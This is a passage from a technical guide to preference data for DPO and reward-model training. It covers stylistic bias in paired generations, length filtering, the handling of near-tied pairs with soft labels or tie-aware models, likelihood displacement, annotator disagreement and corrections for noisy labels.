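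Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that this problem affects any dataset in which one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one. Suppose the first model shows some feature of style in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the second in a fraction $p_r$. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

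$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If 90 per cent of the chosen responses use bold type and 30 per cent of the rejected ones do, a rule that picks the response with bold type, and guesses when both or neither have it, is right 80 per cent of the time. Adding more prompts won't lower that figure, because the new pairs have the same bias. If many models generate the responses and a judge picks between them, each model's responses are sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so much of the bias cancels out.

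To test this, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and made new versions, each with all the responses rewritten by a single pair of models. The original data, which used many generators and a judge, raised that model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the rewritten versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did better with the original data. On GSM8K prompts, a simple classifier using only formatting could tell chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one pair of generators and fairly well for another.

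This conflicts with Geng and colleagues, who found that pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B worked as well as the judged data for training OLMo 2 7B. The size of the trained model can't fully explain the difference, since Curci and colleagues also trained models with seven and eight billion parameters. But they used different models to generate their responses, and some pairs of models may differ more in style than others.

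Using nine generators without a judge helped three of the four models tested. Gemma 2 2B, for example, gained 2.0 points on average instead of 0.8. The results were still well below those from the judged data, so a developer who can afford a judge should not rely on delta pairs alone.

### Length

Larger models tend to write longer answers, and judges tend to prefer long ones, so a wide quality gap often comes with a wide length gap. In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of delta pairs. A model trained on such data learns to write long answers whether or not the extra text is useful.

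Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between the two answers to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. They didn't limit it in other pairs because longer answers often help with reasoning. Training on the filtered data made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on maths tests such as MATH and AIME. In informal tests, though, the team almost always preferred the shorter answers.

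The order reversed after the next stage, reinforcement learning, when the model with length control ended up better and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each answer. They describe the comparison without giving the two models' scores side by side, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The released seven-billion-parameter model, which had length control, scored as follows at each stage.

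| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning after DPO can choose a preference dataset better by doing a short run of reinforcement learning on the model trained with each candidate dataset than by comparing the scores after DPO alone.

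Length control also doesn't remove other clues to the label. In Curci and colleagues' pairs from OLMo 2 models, the chosen response was longer less than half the time, and training on them still gave poor results. Before training, it is worth fitting a small classifier to length and formatting alone. If the classifier predicts the labels much better on the new pairs than on a judged dataset with many generators, the developer should add generators or choose pairs with more similar formatting.

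## Handling near-ties

Some pairs will have responses of about equal quality even if a developer sets the quality gap carefully. In UltraFeedback, the two ratings differ by less than half a point in 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs. A developer can drop such pairs, soften their labels, use a preference model that allows for ties, or train on the chosen response alone. The best option depends on why the responses are hard to separate and whether the developer is training a reward model or using the data directly for DPO.

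### What a forced choice teaches

Suppose an annotator has to choose between two equally good summaries and picks $A$. The right gap $m$ is zero, but this pair, like any pair with a single hard label, keeps pushing the gap up in favour of $A$ without limit. A label that gives each summary a 0.5 probability of winning has the same effect as an even split of labels, so it pulls the gap towards zero. If other pairs in the dataset push the gap to 2, the model gives $A$ a 0.88 probability of winning, and the tied pair pulls the gap back with a weight of 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38.

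In DPO, every pair's reward gap starts at zero, so a pair with a 0.5 label has no effect on the first training step. A dataset of only such pairs would leave the model unchanged. They affect training only by counteracting changes that other pairs cause.

Hard labels would have the same effect on average if annotators broke ties at random, because the opposing updates would cancel out and leave only noise. But judges have habitual preferences. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers seven times in ten, the model can learn a log-odds gap of 0.85 in favour of the longer answer, even though length made no difference to quality in those pairs.

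*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* directly tests forced choices with 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs whose two responses had identical ratings. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama 3 8B's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.2 per cent to 6.3 when both responses had high ratings, and to 7.6 when both had low ones. Mistral 7B's win rate rose slightly, from 1.2 per cent to 2.4 with the high-rated pairs and 1.9 with the low-rated ones.

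Adding ties to a dataset of clear pairs does less damage. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, had a seven-billion-parameter model write 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one as the chosen response.

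DPO on the clear pairs raised the model's BLEURT score from 61.6 to 67.1, excluding one run whose translations were three times too long. With the tied pairs added, the best score was 66.6. For French to English, the scores were 76.5 without the tied pairs and 76.4 with them. For Reddit summaries, the win rates were 71.5 and 69.5 per cent respectively, with a sampling error of about 3 points.

The ties also kept the model closer to the reference model. On the Chinese task with $\beta$ at 0.7, adding them cut the KL divergence from 44 to 13. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The drop is expected, because the loss on a tied pair is lowest when its gap is zero. The tied pairs' gaps barely grew during training, but the clear pairs' gaps also grew much less than they had without the ties.

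### Equal quality or similar wording

Two responses can be equally good even when they differ in content. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) gives an example from HH in which a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program the user wants. The average gap between their scores across ten reward models was 0.003. Nearly identical responses can also differ in quality, as in the invented audit's example of a product with one wrong digit, where only one response is right.

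A reward model's gap can't reliably separate the two cases. Another pair in Liu and colleagues' list, about the meaning and themes of *Oliver Twist*, had an average gap of 0.0. The chosen response lists several themes from the novel, while the rejected one digresses into the difficulty of raising children without enough money, so many readers would not consider the pair a tie.

A pair of equally good responses with different wording needs a softer label or none, but a pair with similar wording and different quality needs its hard label, and may need extra weight because the updates from its two responses nearly cancel. Before treating a pair as a tie, the developer should therefore check any part that has a right answer, by running the code or doing the arithmetic.

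Similar wording may also cause problems in DPO. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, observe that the two responses in a pair often share identical or similar content, and hypothesise that this makes the training signal ambiguous. When two responses begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both log-probabilities and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. Once the responses diverge, identical words follow different contexts and no longer cancel exactly. Training then raises their probability in the preferred response and lowers it in the rejected one, although the words are equally good in both.

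### Likelihood displacement

DPO tends to make both responses less probable even as the gap between them widens, an effect researchers call *likelihood displacement*. For example, suppose a model is completing the sentence "The express train is very ...", and the chosen word is "fast" and the rejected one is "quick". Each word's score is a single internal feature multiplied by 1 for "fast", 2 for "quick" and 0 for "slow".

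The score of "fast" minus the score of "quick" equals a constant minus the feature, so training widens this gap by lowering the feature. Lowering the feature by 1 reduces the score of "fast" by 1 and the score of "quick" by 2, and doesn't change the score of "slow".

| Next word | Multiplier | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast (chosen) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| quick (rejected) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
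| slow | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The DPO loss has fallen because "fast" is now 2.7 times as probable as "quick", when before they were equally probable. But "fast" has also lost probability, and the model now most often writes a third word, which is wrong. The effect may be weaker in a real model, which has many features and can also change the multipliers. It is most likely when the two responses depend on the same features, as near-synonyms do. Training on a near-tie also brings no benefit to offset this harm, since the model had no reason to prefer "fast".

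Pal and colleagues proposed a modified loss, DPOP, to counter this. As *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* gives it, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\ln \sigma\Big(\beta \big[\ln \rho_c - \ln \rho_r - \lambda \max(0, -\ln \rho_c)\big]\Big)$$

where $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ are, as before, the ratios of trained to reference probability. The last term is zero unless the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model. In the train example, the part in square brackets is 1.0 without the penalty and 0.57 with $\lambda$ at 5, so the displaced solution earns less credit.

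Razin and colleagues instead proposed a score that identifies the pairs most likely to cause displacement, so that the developer can remove them. Neither remedy improved on plain DPO when the same paper tested them on UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B. Plain DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 9.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 4.5 per cent for DPOP and 4.3 per cent for DPO with an added SFT term. Razin and colleagues' filter gave 8.1 per cent when it kept 90 per cent of the pairs and 6.2 per cent when it kept half. These methods may have been tuned less carefully than the paper's own. If not, displacement is probably not the main reason that near-ties do harm on this benchmark.

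### Dropping the pair or softening its label

The simplest way to handle near-ties is to drop them, and large developers have done so. According to Chen and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 team trained with DPO only on pairs whose chosen response was labelled "significantly better" or "better", and discarded pairs with similar responses. The developers of Qwen2 mostly avoided near-ties by sampling several responses and pairing the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The experiments on selecting pairs by reward gap also support dropping near-ties for DPO, at least for small models.

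A reward model can use ties more directly. Cohere trained the reward model for *Command A* (2025), a language model with 111 billion parameters, on soft labels, which are target probabilities instead of plain wins. Training had two stages because the reward model tended to memorise its data and got much worse on a second pass. The first stage used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by several reward models together. The second used about 350,000 high-quality pairs, with some labels based on the strength of human preferences and others on groups of models. The most trusted pairs got a fixed label of 0.999, or 0.5 if they were ties.

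A target of 0.999 corresponds to a gap of 6.9, so training stops widening the gap at that point, even for the clearest pairs. Labels between the two extremes can express degrees of preference. For instance, a developer might turn "slightly better" into 0.7 and "much better" into 0.95, which correspond to gaps of 0.85 and 2.94.

For its instruction-following data, Cohere asked annotators to rate two responses to each prompt and left out the ties when forming preference pairs. It used ties elsewhere in its pipeline, but doesn't report the effect of either choice. The finished reward model scored 92.7 per cent on RewardBench, though that score reflects the whole pipeline.

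An older way to use preference strength keeps the hard label and adds a margin $\delta$ to the loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma(m - \delta)$$

With $\delta$ at 1, a pair with a gap of 2 keeps a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.12, so training widens its gap for longer. Liu and colleagues cite Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, as an example of a reward model trained with an adaptive margin, which varies between pairs. A margin can separate strong preferences from weak ones, but it can't keep the gap of a near-tie small. Setting $\delta$ to zero for a near-tie leaves the ordinary loss, which pushes the gap up without limit.

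### Preference models with a tie outcome

A 0.5 label means that each response would win the comparison half the time, whereas an annotator who declares a tie is reporting that neither response won. Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties more than fifty years ago.

Rao and Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. With $m$ as the gap in favour of $A$, the probabilities are

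$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(m - \alpha), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(m - \alpha)\,\sigma(-m - \alpha)$$

The probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie add up to 1, and when $\alpha = 0$ the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\ln 3$, about 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

Davidson's version, from 1970, instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities:

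$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m} + 2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\, P(A \succ B)$$

Here $\nu$ sets how common ties are, and $\nu = 1$ again gives equal responses a 50 per cent chance of tying. Leaving ties aside, the odds of $A$ beating $B$ are still $e^m$, as in the Bradley–Terry model but not in Rao and Kupper's version. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends Davidson's model to comparisons of more than two items, which would suit annotators who rank several answers at once and mark some as equal.

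The table gives the probabilities of the three outcomes (*A* wins, tie, *B* wins) at three gaps.

| Gap *m* | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, –, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88, –, 0.12 | 0.71, 0.25, 0.04 | 0.53, 0.39, 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.98, –, 0.02 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.78, 0.21, 0.01 |

Suppose the current gap is 2 and the annotator declares a tie. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the pair lowers the gap with a weight of 0.67, compared with 0.38 for a 0.5 label and 0.23 under Davidson's model. If the annotator says $A$ won, the pair raises the gap with a weight of 0.29, more than twice the 0.12 under ordinary DPO. On clear pairs, Rao and Kupper's loss is the margin loss with $\delta = \alpha$, so it separates them more strongly than ordinary DPO while also keeping the gap small on tied pairs.

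Liu and colleagues apply the same model to annotators who have such a threshold but must always pick a winner. If they break ties at random, $A$ wins with probability $P(A \succ B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$. At a true gap of 2 with $\alpha = \ln 3$, this probability is 0.71 plus half of 0.25, or about 0.83, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these labels learns a gap of only 1.61. A true gap of 0.5 shrinks to 0.38. Small gaps shrink proportionally more, though the absolute loss never exceeds 0.51 for this $\alpha$.

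Their experiments are less informative than the derivation. They asked two language models whether the responses in each HH pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 70B labeled 847 as ties and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553. This fourfold difference is a reason not to rely on a single model to identify ties. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO and with a tie-aware version. The tie-aware version's advantage grew with the share of ties in the data and was largest when every pair was a tie. In that case, however, the implicit gaps all start at zero, where the tie loss is already at its minimum, so the tie-aware method should leave the model unchanged. The result mainly shows that DPO on forced choices between tied responses was worse than no preference training.

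Chen and colleagues tested two tie-aware versions of DPO on translation and summarisation. On the Chinese translation task, both versions, trained with tied pairs included, reached the same BLEURT score as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, 67.1. They reached it at a KL divergence from the reference model of about 12 or 13, while ordinary DPO needed at least 29. On summarisation, with $\beta$ at 0.3, adding ties lowered ordinary DPO's win rate from 63.7 to 58.6 per cent, while the tie-aware versions achieved 68.0 and 68.8. With a smaller $\beta$, ordinary DPO on clear pairs could still match the best tie-aware result of 71.5 per cent. Modelling ties therefore produced a model about as good overall as ordinary DPO's, and usually closer to its reference.

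The ties in these experiments came from BLEURT scores or, for the summaries, from the implicit gaps of an earlier DPO model, rather than from human labels. Two translations with nearly equal BLEURT scores may also have nearly identical wording, so the results may not carry over to chatbot answers that are equally good but very different. Chen and colleagues checked the summary ties by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every tied pair. DPO then scored 60.9 per cent instead of 58.6, a difference well within sampling error, which is consistent with the labels on those pairs being arbitrary.

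### Training on the chosen response alone

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, published in February 2026, proposes MixDPO, which treats near-ties as bad comparisons that may still contain good answers. The developer sorts the pairs by rating gap, from widest to narrowest, and trains with DPO until the gap falls below 0.5. For the remaining pairs, the loss switches to SFT on only the chosen responses. With UltraFeedback, the SFT stage covers the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps.

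The table compares MixDPO with DPO on all pairs and with Gao and colleagues' filtering method, which keeps only the pairs with low validation loss. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user requests, and a language model judges the responses. The paper gives two Arena-Hard win rates without clearly distinguishing them, so the table shows both.

| Test and model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, filtered pairs | MixDPO |
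|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Llama 3 8B | 9.4 | 8.9 | 14.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Mistral 7B | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw: Llama 3 8B | 16.8 | 30.4 | 36.7 |
| Arena-Hard: Llama 3 8B | 20.4, 31.2 | 20.5, 32.1 | 16.6, 26.3 |
| Arena-Hard: Mistral 7B | 10.0, 15.0 | 10.2, 16.6 | 10.2, 20.5 |
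| MT-Bench (out of 10): Llama 3 8B | 5.94 | 5.82 | 6.17 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10): Mistral 7B | 5.14 | 4.98 | 5.55 |

MixDPO wins clearly on AlpacaEval 2 and slightly on MT-Bench, but with Llama it loses to plain DPO on Arena-Hard by 4 or 5 points, contrary to the paper's claim of consistent improvement. The filtered baseline is also suspiciously weak, since it beat plain DPO by nearly 7 points with Llama 3 8B in Gao and colleagues' own comparison, though that comparison used a different judge.

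The SFT stage itself seems to help. The paper compared three ways of finishing the same run: continuing with DPO on the near-ties, stopping before them, and switching to SFT. Switching gave a notably higher length-controlled win rate than stopping. However, using SFT on too many pairs does harm. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 moved 18,653 pairs to SFT and cut Llama's score from 14.4 to 6.5 per cent, below that of plain DPO. At a threshold of 1.5, about half the dataset went to SFT and the score was 3.8 per cent, almost the same as before preference training.

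Which pairs are chosen matters as much as how many. When the researchers applied SFT to the tenth of pairs with the second-smallest gaps and left the tenth with the smallest gaps to DPO, Llama scored 8.7. This supports the idea that near-ties suit SFT better than DPO, but it also means that moderately noisy ratings could eliminate the whole gain.

The paper's explanation, that near-identical responses cause likelihood displacement and SFT avoids it, does not fit its measurements very well. MixDPO selects pairs by the gap in their ratings, not by wording, and in this dataset pairs with small gaps had less similar responses. Selecting pairs by the distance between the responses' representations gave a score of 8.8, though with a different learning rate. A simpler explanation is that removing arbitrary labels from DPO avoids some damage, and a short period of SFT at the end restores some of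 the performance lost during DPO. For example, Mistral scored 38.5 per cent on GSM8K before preference training, 30.5 after DPO and 38.5 after MixDPO.

### What dropping ties loses

A tie between two different answers is evidence that the difference between them does not matter. Suppose that in every clear pair the chosen answer is both more accurate and longer, by one unit each, and that judges prefer it nine times in ten. A reward model that adds up a weight for accuracy, $w_a$, and a weight for length, $w_l$, has to satisfy

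$$w_a + w_l = 2.20$$

A weight of 2.20 on accuracy and 0 on length fits these pairs perfectly, but so does the reverse, and adding more clear pairs of the same kind won't show which is right. Ties between a short answer and a long one that are equally accurate will. The best score gap for these ties is zero, which requires $w_l = 0$ and leaves accuracy with the full 2.20. A developer who throws these ties away discards the evidence that length is irrelevant. Ties between nearly identical answers provide almost no such evidence, because the answers barely differ in length.

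Dropping ties also worsens calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often each response wins. Chen and colleagues measured the implicit gaps of their translation models on held-out pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1.

| Training | Gap on clear pairs (mean ± standard deviation) | Gap on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
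| Rao–Kupper, ties added | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, ties added | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the average gap on tied pairs was close to zero, but only because very large gaps in both directions cancelled out. A gap of 13 implies near certainty that one translation is better, even though BLEURT scored the two almost equally. When the researchers used the gaps to sort held-out pairs into wins and ties by Rao and Kupper's rule, the model trained on clear pairs alone correctly identified 33 per cent of the ties, against 72 per cent for the model trained with the matching loss. However, the matching-loss model scored lower on clear pairs, at 75 per cent instead of 87. *Reward Lightning* (2026) describes the same problem in reward models for video, where the ordinary loss often gives tied pairs sizeable gaps and a tie-aware loss keeps them near zero.

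Poor calibration matters little if the developer only wants a chatbot from a single round of DPO. It matters more for a reward model, because reinforcement learning will push the chatbot toward whatever scores higher, even when the gap is between two equally good styles. It also matters when the developer uses score gaps to choose the next round of training pairs.

For a reward model, it is therefore worth letting annotators declare ties and keeping those whose answers differ in length, tone or format. Labelling these ties 0.5 requires almost no change to the training code. For DPO, dropping near-ties remains the safer default, but a tie-aware loss is worth trying if the labels include real ties and the model must stay close to its reference. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared a tie-aware loss with 0.5 labels, so a developer who has ties should try 0.5 labels first,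 as they are simpler. SFT on the chosen responses suits a small remainder of near-ties at the end of training, if those responses are good enough to imitate.

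## Handling conflicting pairs

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. One response explains how, the other declines, and two annotators prefer different responses. One annotator may have misread a response. They may disagree about how much weight a chatbot should give to the risk of helping a burglar. Or they may have had different instructions, one to pick the more helpful response and the other to pick the less harmful one.

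The training loss does not distinguish between conflicts caused by mistakes, differences in taste, and clashing goals, but each needs a different remedy. Developers need to correct mistakes. When tastes differ, they need to decide whom the model should serve, and when goals clash, they need to decide how much of each goal to include.

### Recognising the cause

A label is probably a mistake if a second look shows that the other response is better, for instance when the annotator rereads the pair and changes their mind or when someone runs the code. Reward models can help find labels to check. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH, with the pairs in a different order each time. For about 25 per cent of the pairs, the models on average scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one, even though all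 ten had trained on those labels.

On validation pairs, GPT-4's judgements matched 96 per cent of the labels for the 500 pairs with the widest positive gaps, 54 per cent for pairs with gaps near zero, and 16 per cent for the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. A strongly negative average gap is therefore a good sign of a wrong label, at least in HH. But ten models trained on the same data share its biases, so they won't reveal a mistake that most annotators make.

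An annotator who likes short answers will keep choosing them, whereas accidental clicks show no such pattern. To distinguish taste from error, the developer needs several labels per pair and a record of who gave each one. Published datasets usually contain only the combined label, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two of them for *Diverging Preferences*. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses, at least one of them strongly, in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs. They had strong preferences on both sides in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

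The researchers read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset to find the causes, allowing more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A developer who treated every disagreement as an annotation error would mostly be overruling legitimate preferences. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, annotators disagreed about whether 356 words or 53 was the better length for an answer. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server. One response interpreted this as a request to describe itself, and the other as a request to show a command prompt. The samples are small, and the readers agreed only moderately on the causes of the disagreements.

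A clash of goals follows the instructions or the source of the data, so it is easy to recognise if the developer keeps a record of both with each pair. Without that record, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, offer a statistical test. They call anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input *hidden context*. Their reward model gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$ instead of a single score, and they compute

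$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(\mu)}{\text{Var}(\mu) + \text{E}[s^2]}$$

On HH, the text itself explained a fraction of 0.89 of the variation in scores for the pairs labelled for helpfulness, 0.77 for those labelled for harmlessness, and 0.53 for the two together. A sharp drop after combining two sources suggests that they reward different things. A low value alone doesn't identify the missing context, since annotators with different tastes would also lower it.

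### How wrong labels change the fit

Suppose a fraction $p$ of people prefer $A$ to $B$, and mistakes reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. The share of labels favouring $A$ is then

$$p' = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

If the true preference is 0.9 and 20 per cent of labels are flipped, the observed preference is (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74, and the best-fitting gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

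| True preference for *A* | Gap, no flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Random flips shrink wide gaps proportionally more than narrow ones, which is the opposite of the parameter shrinkage that Deng and colleagues describe. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, no gap can exceed 1.39, even when one response is clearly better.

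If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, the probability $p$ that a response is labelled as the better of the two becomes $p'$, where $p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)(p - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The same response therefore remains the more likely choice as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but each pair provides less evidence. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that a noise-corrected version of DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs to guarantee the same quality. The factor is 1.6 with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 2.8 with 20 per cent, 6.3 with 30 per cent and 25 with 40 per cent. A few wrong labels should therefore do little harm, but each further increase in their share should do more.

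In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote pairs of Reddit summaries and chatbot replies, and the researchers labelled the pairs so that 5 to 50 per cent of the labels were wrong. After DPO, they measured how often the trained model's responses scored higher than the SFT model's.

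Below 30 per cent noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45 per cent noise, the trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time, and training made the model worse only when the labels were completely random. The results were similar whether the wrong labels were spread evenly or concentrated on close comparisons. Gao, Alon and Metzler also collect earlier estimates of noise in real preference data, most of which fall between 20 and 40 per cent, where added noise begins to lower the win rate faster.

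More recent work finds similar damage. In *PORT* (2026), raising the share of flipped labels from 20 to 40 per cent lowered the rate of safe responses from 0.45 to 0.38 under ordinary preference optimisation. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, the same increase raised the error in the fitted weights from 0.285 to 0.612, even with the paper's own robust method.

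Wang and colleagues sorted HH by average gap, divided it into tenths and trained a separate reward model on each. On validation pairs, the models trained on the two tenths with the most negative gaps did worse than guessing, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and those trained on the other six did better than guessing. The tenth with the largest positive gaps did not produce the best model, perhaps because it taught the model only superficial patterns.

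### Correcting, smoothing or dropping labels

A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the loss. If $L(m)$ is the ordinary loss for a pair with gap $m$, and $L(-m)$ is the loss with the label reversed, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this loss equals the loss on the correct labels. In the example above, where 74 per cent of the labels favour $A$, it is again lowest at a gap of 2.20.

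*Label smoothing* uses almost the same loss, but with a plus sign: $(1-\varepsilon)L(m) + \varepsilon L(-m)$. Like the soft labels for near-ties, it prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't undo the effect of the flips. In the example, the target becomes $0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.644$, so the gap shrinks further, from 1.05 to 0.59.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 clear pairs and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. The table gives the average score from a sentiment classifier. For DPO, they trained the model for 1,000 steps. For reinforcement learning, they first trained a reward model for 1,000 steps and then used it to train the model.

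| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped: ordinary loss | Smoothed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Smoothing made DPO slightly worse but helped the reward model, possibly because reinforcement learning can still use scores that are in the right order but close together. Flipped labels hurt training with a reward model more than training with DPO, contrary to the usual view that DPO is more sensitive. This result comes from one simple task with a small model, which is not enough to overturn that view.

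The corrected loss did so well partly because the researchers knew the error rate and had flipped the labels evenly. On HH they knew neither the rate nor the pattern, so they tried several values of $\varepsilon$, and 0.1 worked best. With Llama 2 7B, the corrected loss raised the win rate by 51 per cent over the SFT model, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary DPO and 39 per cent for smoothing. The best value of $\varepsilon$ is well below most estimates of HH's noise, as one would expect if many of its "wrong" labels are near-ties or differences of opinion.

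Setting $\varepsilon$ too high is risky. If 90 per cent of the labels favour $A$ and none were flipped, correcting for a 20 per cent flip rate implies a true preference of $(0.9 - 0.2)/0.6$, or 117 per cent, and no finite gap is large enough. A similar problem arises when a pair has only one label. Its weight never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.33 here, so a model that can memorise individual pairs will keep widening the gap. The developer should therefore start with a low value and stop training when accuracy on checked pairs stops improving.

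Errors in real data are rarely spread evenly, so newer methods adjust individual pairs or words. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the chance that each pair is mislabelled from features such as response length and reward margin, and alternates between updating that estimate and training the language model. *PORT* reduces the weight of words in the rejected response to which the model assigns unusually high probability. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, *PORT* raised the rate of safe responses to 0.53, 0.05 above the best competing method.

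Reversing suspicious labels is simpler, but it only helps when more than half of the selected labels are wrong. By GPT-4's judgement, reversing the labels on Wang and colleagues' 500 most negative pairs would raise the share of correct labels from 16 to 84 per cent, while reversing those near zero would lower it from 54 to 46 per cent. After Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in the two most negative tenths of HH, these pairs improved the reward model instead of harming it. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that DPO also improved when the researchers reversed every label that disagreed with a reward model's ranking, about 25 per cent of HH and 20 per cent of the TL;DR summaries. Reversing labels in UltraFeedback helped far less, so the benefit probably depends on how noisy the dataset is.

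In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, reward models trained on corrected or smoothed labels made training more stable. GPT-4 judged the resulting chatbots clearly better on harmful prompts but only slightly better on helpful ones. But HH combines two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both may rank a pair opposite to its label because the label serves the other goal. Developers could try reversing labels within each goal's data separately, since reversing them across the combined data could erase the less common goal by treating its labels as noise.

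Dropping doubtful pairs is safer than reversing them when nobody can check the labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler removed every pair whose two responses had similar scores. This clearly improved the model when errors were concentrated in close comparisons, even when it removed more than half the pairs. It didn't help when errors were spread evenly, because clear comparisons were then just as likely to be mislabelled. The filter also used the same reward model that defined the correct labels, and no developer has such a model in practice. Stronger regularisation, through a higher $\beta$ or more dropout, was no substitute for removing pairs and sometimes made the results worse.

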